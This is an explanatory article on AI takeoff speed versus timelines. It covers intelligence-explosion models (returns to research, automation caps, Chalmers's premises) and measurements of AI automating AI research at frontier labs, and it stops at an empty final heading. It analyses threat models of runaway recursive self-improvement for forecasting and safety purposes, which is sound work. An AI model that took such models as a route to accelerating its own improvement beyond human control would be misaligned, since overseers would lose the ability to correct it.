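# Does steady AI progress imply a rapid takeoff? The assumptions, and how they differ from timeline forecasts

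## When advanced AI arrives and how fast it then improves

A timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone, such as doing the work of a human researcher. Forecasters also want to know how fast AI will improve around and after that point. They call the passage from one stated level of ability to a much higher one a takeoff. AI has improved fairly steadily for years, but people with the same timeline can disagree completely about whether that steadiness implies a rapid takeoff.

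Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, describes such a disagreement in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In the example, two people both expect that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, but they expect very different things of 2029 and 2030. One holds what Cotra calls the classic fast view, in which each improvement speeds up the next once AI fully automates AI research, and AI far surpasses any human within months. That AI then needs months, weeks or days to create technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology, that would have taken human scientists centuries. The other forecaster also expects AI to improve AI, but thinks the loop needs machines that can build the chips and power plants as well. On this "slow" view, the world still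 becomes unrecognisable, but over years.

Cotra suspects that most people who worry little about AI expect no takeoff at all. In their view, AI scientists will make research modestly faster, or just keep it at its old pace when it would otherwise have stagnated.

People disagree about how much AI progress would accelerate once AI could do AI research. For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI can replace human researchers. The experts thought AI progress would then be more likely than not to accelerate threefold, but some of the superforecasters were much more sceptical. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, describes a similar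 divide over the use of AI in AI research, which some observers see as a step towards rapid acceleration and others as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

This disagreement matters because the leading country could probably impose its will on the rest if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but not if it became only a six-month lead in weapons technology.

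### What a timeline states

A timeline is usually a probability distribution over dates. People tend to quote its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. For example, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group best known for the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when a milestone called the Automated Coder will arrive. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put his median at mid-2028, and Eli Lifland, another, put his at mid-2030. Both dates were about a year and a half earlier than the ones they had given three months before.

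Readers often miss the conditions attached to such a date. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether it was forecasting what will happen or what could happen if nobody slowed AI down. It then settled on forecasts that assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government pause on AI research would not prove them wrong.

### Where a takeoff starts and ends

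Takeoff speed is the time a takeoff takes. An estimate of it is meaningful only if it specifies the starting point, the end point and what is expected to grow between them. Forecasters have defined these in at least four different ways.

The oldest of these definitions comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes takeoff as the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both endpoints are imprecise. "Human-level AI", or artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed test, and Planned Obsolescence points out that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a weaker version of it. Starting from a weaker version makes takeoff look longer, even if forecasts of what AI will do in any given year stay the same.

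Tom Davidson chose an earlier starting point in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that businesses would find the switch profitable and could make it within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He valued the 20% at about $10 trillion a year, because world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to pay for human labour.

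Davidson's picture of the future gives takeoff lengths from less than one year to more than four, depending on the interval measured. His simulations gave a median of 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in AI software and hardware research. The second figure is longer because AI research may be easier to automate than most work, and so reach its own 20% mark earlier. For Bostrom's interval, from AGI to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess was less than a year.

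The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI companies' progress, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence semi-precisely as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The stages in between include an AI that also matches the top human researcher in "research taste", the judgement of which experiments to run and what to learn from them, and an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually everything. Measuring from the Automated Coder therefore includes a period when AI writes all the code but humans still choose the experiments, which a measurement starting at full automation of research would leave out.

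In December 2025, Lifland forecast a later arrival for the Automated Coder than the model produced with his settings, but a faster passage from there to superintelligence. The model's median for the Automated Coder was late 2030. He put it at mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The model also gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of the Automated Coder. He raised that to 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

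Takeoff speed can also be measured by economic growth. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a series that maps debates about AI risk, uses the doubling time of the world economy, meaning the time it takes to double in size, once human-level AI has matured. Growth of 3% a year doubles an economy in about 23 years. Davidson considered a similar measure, the number of years growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year, a rise that would cut the doubling time from 14 years to under three. Output is convenient to use because statisticians already measure it, but it could show a slow takeoff even if AI became vastly more able, because regulation, habit or a lack of robots could keep the economy growing much as before.

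Subtracting the median of one timeline from the median of another gives the wrong estimate of the time between two milestones, as Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Greenblatt and Cotra both forecast "parity", the point at which a field would do better to fire all its humans than to go back to the AI of 2020. For AI research, Cotra's median is early 2030 and Greenblatt's is early 2031. For the whole industry that produces AI, from mines to chip factories, Cotra's median is mid-2032 and Greenblatt's is late 2034, though his version also includes the ability to win wars. Subtracting these medians would put the gap at about two and a half years for Cotra and nearly four for Greenblatt.

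The gap between two milestones' median dates can be much longer than the median wait between them, because every milestone has some chance of taking a very long time and the later date is subject to both delays. Suppose a first milestone takes one year with a probability of 60% and ten years with a probability of 40%, and a second then takes a further one or ten years at the same odds. The median date for the first is year one. The second has only a 36% chance of arriving by year two, and its median is year eleven. The medians are ten years apart, but the median wait is one year. Greenblatt's forecasts show a milder version of this. His medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything are about three and a half years apart, but he puts the median wait at about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035.

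### What drives progress, and effective compute

AI systems get their abilities from training, a very large calculation that adjusts a program until it performs well. Better chips do more of this calculation for each dollar. Higher spending buys more chips and lets a company devote more of them to a single training run, though no run can use more than all the chips in the world. Better software, meaning better training methods, reaches the same ability with less calculation. In 2023 Davidson estimated that software efficiency was doubling roughly once a year. Data, the text and practice tasks from which an AI learns, also matters but is harder to quantify. Davidson's model omits it, and the AI Futures Project assumes that it improves in step with software.

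Forecasters often fold chips, spending and software into one quantity, effective compute. It is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it:

effective compute = software efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

If one calculation with 2025 software achieves as much as ten with 2020 software, a 2025 training run has ten times the effective compute of a 2020 run on the same chips. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so if computing power triples and software efficiency doubles in a year, effective compute grows sixfold.

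This lets Davidson describe takeoff as a distance and a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do them all. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four tenfold steps, though he found anything from one step to eight plausible. Human investment alone would give a speed of about half a step a year (roughly a tripling of effective compute), which would cover the distance in eight years. A more careful simulation of that investment, with more bottlenecks, gave about 12 years. When Davidson then let AI do part of the research and raise economic output, the time fell to about five years. Varying all the uncertain inputs lowered the median to about three.

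The fall from 12 years to five comes from assuming that AI will speed up its own development, and from a particular view of how strongly it will do so, rather than from extending the existing trend. The totals are uncertain because they rest on a guess about distance that spans seven tenfold steps. The same model's median year for AGI was 2043, but the AI Futures Project found that the median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and software, both of which improved faster than Davidson expected.

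Effective compute also has a weakness, because it depends on how ability is measured. Showing that new software is ten times as efficient requires comparing training runs that reach the same level of ability, and a different measure of ability may give a different efficiency gain. The AI Futures Project gave this as a reason for switching its main display in August 2026 to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI. The group also increasingly doubts that a single number for training compute can determine what an AI can do.

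### Fast does not mean sudden

A fast takeoff need not be a sudden leap from an ordinary chatbot to a superintelligence, because speed and continuity are separate properties. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* uses "discontinuity" only for a very large, sudden jump, far above the earlier trend, that does not come from AI improving itself. Such a jump could happen if the last missing piece of a design made all the others work. The most likely example is a computer copy of a human brain, because a copy that is 99% finished would presumably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. A jump could also happen if there were enough spare hardware to immediately run enormous numbers of copies of the first human-level AI.

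An intelligence explosion is an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and it can build up smoothly. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* describes a company whose AI can fully replace its employees. The company could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold, and if those AIs worked on AI research, they might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Whether so many extra workers would speed up research that much is open to dispute, but the scenario doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Davidson's model assumes that ability rises continuously with research effort, yet a tenth of its simulated takeoffs last less than ten months.

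*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* classifies some well-known positions in this way, including those of AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano and economist Robin Hanson.

| Position | Intelligence explosion? | Sudden jump around human level? | World economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Growth keeps accelerating, with no significant doublings at an intermediate pace |
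| Christiano | Yes | No | Growth keeps accelerating, but passes through complete doublings of about a year |
| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles over years or longer |

Christiano's position is called "slow takeoff" in much of the literature, which can mislead newcomers, because an economy that doubles in a year is growing faster than any country ever has over a sustained period. Hanson's scenario is a new steady rate of growth, without an explosion or a jump, but that rate would seem explosive to anyone living through it.

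### Two claims, true or false separately

Dates and speeds combine freely, at least as a matter of logic. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines one combination, an early arrival with a gradual aftermath, and attributes to OpenAI a strategy that assumes it is the safest. One can equally imagine human-level AI that arrives in 2060 and becomes superintelligent by the following spring. In practice a forecaster's views on the two tend to go together, and Cotra thinks that anyone who expects a slower takeoff should probably expect later dates as well. But an argument for one of the following sentences is not yet an argument for the other:

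- By the end of 2030, AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.
- Whenever AI first becomes able to do all that work, superintelligence will follow within a year.

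## Why steady progress does not by itself imply a takeoff

Long before there was a trend in AI to extrapolate, people argued that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued this from a definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

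Good's premises establish at most that each machine could design a better one, not how much better it would be or how long the work would take. A long line of machines, each slightly better than the last and each taking ten years to build, would satisfy the premises without anything resembling an explosion.

Good came closest to filling this gap in a reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He was guessing that the distance from human level to far beyond it is short, and he gave no evidence for this.

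### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, split the argument into premises that a critic can attack one at a time. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

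1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate effort to stop the research. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to copy in software. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster. The second premise relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm is probably extendible, unlike ordinary human reproduction.

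The third premise is Good's loop, which depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would still be more intelligent than its designer, but even over an endless series, intelligence would rise by only about 21% in total.

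Chalmers doubts that returns diminish like this, because small differences in design ability among humans seem to make a large difference to what they design. Alan Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. The example supports the claim that talent matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about whether the next improvement will be harder to find than the last, which the proportionality thesis depends on.

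Chalmers's conclusion also requires less speed than many people assume. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the "singularity hypothesis," describes it as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow at a rapidly accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. But Chalmers's three premises could all be true even if AI++ arrived forty years after AI, through steady improvement.

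Chalmers also discusses a "speed explosion", which does start from a trend. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who appears above as an advocate of sudden takeoff, imagined that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by its designers. Once the designers are AIs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the designers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the series runs to infinity within four years. (Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing this argument.)

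The historical trend in this example is a steady doubling every two years. The explosion comes from assuming that those two years are thinking time, which faster computers shorten. If a doubling instead takes two years because a chip factory takes that long to build, the same trend continues. The example also assumes that later doublings need no more thought than earlier ones.

### What counts as steady

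Whether progress looks steady depends on how one measures it. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo rating points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, ignoring draws. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising by a third every year and tenfold every eight years. Chalmers similarly argues that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm.

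One of the best-known trends in AI is the rise in METR's time horizon. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, mostly by paying professionals to do it. It then tests an AI on the tasks and finds the task length at which the AI's predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works.

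METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, which multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of about five hours and twenty minutes, with a plausible range of three to twelve hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares several curves for the models released up to March 2025. An exponential fits them much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date.

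This exponential is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. A chart of the share of one-hour tasks that each model completes would instead be S-shaped, staying near zero for years, then rising rapidly and leveling off near 100%. A reader of the second chart might see a sudden breakthrough followed by stagnation, even though both charts would show the same models.

The doubling time is shorter in recent years, at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Some of the change comes from the choice of tasks, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a takeoff has begun. These figures use METR's current set of 228 tasks, while its earlier set of 170 gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

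The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get barely harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise since GPT-4 fell within this easier range, so that part of the curve may exaggerate how much AI improved. For the same reason, the later gains, from about one hour to five, look more impressive.

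None of this means the trend isn't real. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) changed how the calculation treats uncertain human completion times and found that the doubling times changed by no more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also change the doubling time.

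Progress on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to progress on another. METR's latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describe the abilities that matter for AI research and development (R&D) as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models continued to improve exponentially at some tasks but were weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

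Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from the models' general test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These inferred horizons are not METR's own measurements, and METR has always warned that its tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The slower growth is the more serious part of Naam's case, because a difference in level would not matter much for takeoff if both measures grew at the same pace, but the growth data cover only a few months.

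### A model of AI that improves AI

Even a perfect measure of past progress would not show what caused it. Companies made steady gains by using more researchers and more chips every year. Predicting what would happen if AI did the research requires knowing how much progress a given amount of research produces, and how that changes as the easy ideas run out.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant, the percentage rate at which software improves is

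growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once the software is twice as good.

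While humans do the research, progress is steady if effort grows just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Software quality then doubles λ/β times whenever research effort doubles. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times software quality doubles when *cumulative* research effort doubles.

Very different values of r can produce the same steady trend in software efficiency. Suppose that efficiency doubles every year. This could happen because r is 0.5 and companies quadruple their research effort every year, or because r is 2 and they increase it by about 41% every year.

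They come apart once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, AI still improves AI and each system is better than the last, but progress slows down. In the example above, the first company's progress would slow after automation and the second company's would accelerate, although nobody could have used the trend to tell the companies apart.

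Small differences in r add up. Suppose that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes six months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), which gives these times:

| r | β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6 months | 12 months | about 28 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
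| 1.2 | 0.83 | 6 months | 3.8 months | about 2 months | 3.1 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The value of r determines whether the doublings get shorter, but λ also affects how quickly they shorten. With an r of 1.2, if λ were 0.5 instead of 1, the tenth doubling would take about three and a half months. Researchers' estimates of r for AI have wide ranges, and most include values both above and below 1.

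Some papers define r differently. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A in the equation for the absolute rate of progress rather than the percentage rate. Both versions of r equal 1 where progress starts to accelerate, so the difference is easy to miss. But if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 2 while Forethought's r is 1.5.

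The model also needs a measure of software quality, A, and Chan and colleagues admit that the best one is unclear. If A measures how efficiently an AI runs, doubling it clearly allows twice as many AI researchers. If A measures how efficiently a company can train an AI of a given ability, progress produces smarter researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the added intelligence is worth a proportionate increase in numbers, which they call potentially questionable. Forethought notes that the version based on running efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, and suggests treating it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

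### Faster progress and accelerating progress

"AI will speed up AI research" can mean at least three things. It could be a constant speed-up, in which progress becomes, say, three times as fast and stays there. On a logarithmic chart, the line gets steeper once and is then straight again. It could mean that AI's contribution keeps progress growing exponentially, as when r is 1, possibly at the same pace as before. Or it could mean super-exponential growth, in which the percentage rate itself keeps rising and the line bends upwards. (In some models of this kind, growth is singular, meaning that it would reach infinity at a finite date.)

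Even a constant speed-up can be drastic. If progress became ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the old pace would take a year. Software efficiency that used to double once a year would grow about a thousandfold in a year. Because this compresses years of progress into months, it would count as an intelligence explosion even if progress never accelerated again.

For the same reason, an r below 1 does not rule out a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an initial speed-up when AI first automates the research, after which progress may slow down again if the feedback is too weak. Suppose that automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast, so that the first doubling in the table takes 0.6 months instead of six. All ten doublings would then take about 15 months even with r at 0.8, compared with more than three years with r at 1.2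 and no initial jump. Progress that starts fast enough can therefore get further ahead than accelerating progress even while it slows down, at least over a limited distance.

The jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current systems do. By comparison, the companies employ thousands. But research might not speed up in proportion.

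### What a rapid takeoff requires

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They think AI is on track to automate most of AI research within a few years and possibly all of it, and that this could cause an intelligence explosion. They call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but consider the stakes high enough for governments to prepare urgently.

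Their case for an intelligence explosion rests on a loop in which AI enlarges the research workforce and the workforce produces better AI, rather than on extending a trend. They argue that the explosion would be a qualitative change from progress that has been rapid but largely steady. To show why the size of the workforce matters, they argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if those researchers worked ten times slower.

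Better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips, so this kind of feedback is not new. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it could do an ever larger share of the work. They focus on software because a company can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, while new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Forethought argues that if the software loop proved too weak to cause an explosion, AI could still cause one through better chips and more chip factories, though it would probably be less sudden.

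Chan and colleagues name four frictions that work against the loop: tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, and processes that simply take time. A fast, accelerating takeoff driven by software has to overcome all four, and its effects then have to reach beyond AI research. This gives five premises:

1. **AI takes over most of AI research.** If humans still have to do some essential part of the work, they may set the pace for everything else.
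2. **Research gains outpace the growing difficulty of new ideas.** In the model, this means that r is above 1 and stays there for long enough to matter.
3. **Limited computing power does not stop the loop.** AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and new systems may need data that a company cannot simply generate.
4. **Rounds of improvement get shorter and room for improvement remains.** Training a leading model can take three months or more, and software cannot become more efficient for ever.
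5. **Gains in AI research spread to other abilities and to the economy.** Chalmers calls the possible failure of this premise a correlation obstacle: programming ability might explode without a similar rise in the ability to solve scientific or social problems.

The world would look different depending on which of these premises were false. If only the second were false, AI progress might still jump when automation arrived and then fade. If only the fifth were false, AI companies could have systems that improve themselves rapidly while medicine, manufacturing and government changed much more slowly.

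## First premise: AI takes over most of AI research

AI can speed up AI research without doing all of it, but the work left to humans limits the speed-up. The limit depends on how much work humans still have to do and on whether more AI work can make up for too little human work.

### How much automation the argument needs

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, with 80 spent on work that AI could do, such as writing code, and 20 on work that only humans can do, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. If AI does its part instantly, the project takes 20 days, so the team works five times as fast. It can't go any faster while each project still needs 20 days of human work.

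In practice, the team might find ways around the shortage. If good judgement is scarce but experiments are easy to run, it can try twenty mediocre ideas instead of searching for the best one. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 for car bodies and engines, because extra engines can't make up for a missing body, and high for butter and margarine. As long as σ is below 1, the scarce input still caps the result, but a higher σ raises the cap.

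Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives this cap for AI research. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, and AI labour is unlimited, a company can do at most this many times as much research as its human staff could do alone:

cap = 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With 80% of tasks automated, the cap is 5 if σ is 0 and about 62 if σ is 0.61. In both cases, moving all the humans onto the remaining fifth of the tasks contributes a factor of 5. When σ is 0.61, abundant AI work on the other tasks multiplies that by about 12.

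| Share of tasks automated | Cap if σ = 0 | Cap if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |

A company with a finite supply of AI labour would fall short of these caps. With 80% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, AI labour equal to 10 times the human workforce would multiply research output by about 10. AI labour equal to 100 times the workforce would multiply it by about 33, and 1,000 times the workforce by about 52.

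The last column is also much less certain than it looks. Tadepalli takes the 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. Estimates of how easily computing power can replace research staff range from "not at all" to "quite easily".

The amount of automation the argument needs therefore depends on its conclusion. A one-off tenfold increase in research requires at least 90% automation if σ is 0, but only about 59% if σ is 0.61. AI progress would probably speed up by less than research does, because ideas get harder to find and experiments need chips. For an acceleration to sustain itself, AI's share has to keep rising, because the cap is finite at any fixed share below 100%.

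However, AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of the work. One of METR's (2026) objections to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was that Anthropic had overlooked this possibility.

### How much of the work AI does already

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

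The share is much smaller when Anthropic counts all of its research and development, as it did in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of this work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. To get these figures, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. As Tadepalli points out, outsiders can't check the figures because the company published only the overall shares, not the list of tasks or their ratings.

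If AI did only that 26%, the first row of the table would apply, and even unlimited AI labour would have little effect. But AI also helps with a lot of the other 74%, so the true limit is higher.

OpenAI also describes heavy use under close supervision. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

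These workdays measure running time, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem. Over the previous six months, humans had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, but this is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that implements it. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

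### Why writing the code is not doing the research

Research at an AI company also includes choosing a problem, designing an experiment, interpreting the result and deciding whether to trust it. Anthropic considers Claude at least as good as skilled humans at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified, but much worse at choosing goals.

In one of its regular tests, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, with the fixed goal of making the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

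Claude can also run a longer project if humans define it well. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of agents to work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

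The best objection to extrapolating from such successes is that choosing the problem may matter most. Anthropic replies that most AI progress is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Even if AI never develops good research judgement, each human could direct far more work than before.

Both sides could be right. With σ at 0, if setting the direction were 5% of the work and AI did all the rest, research could speed up by as much as 20 times and then stop speeding up. That would be a drastic change, but the loop would sustain itself only if AI also got better at judgement.

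There is some evidence that AI is getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, these numbers don't show that AI has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, although it depends on an AI judge and concerns only the next step in a project that a human had already chosen.

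### Coding uplift in surveys and experiments

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers who use it. Some forecasters extrapolate it to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, so errors in measuring it affect timeline forecasts as well as takeoff forecasts.

The highest estimates come from surveys. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent thought Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical and calls for credible internal measurements. METR had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

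People also seem to be bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more recent AI tools. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, which corresponds to coding uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. The plausible range for each group includes no speed-up.

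METR considers these figures too low, mainly because many of the developers who benefit most from AI no longer want to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. In addition, it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

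Differences in what the studies measured, rather than bias, may explain much of the gap between 1.2x and 4x. METR timed open-source developers using the AI of late 2025 on tasks they had chosen in advance, while Anthropic asked its own researchers about their total output with a newer and stronger model. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answers were 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value. People use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and these tend to be worth less than the ones they would have done anyway.

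### From more code to faster progress

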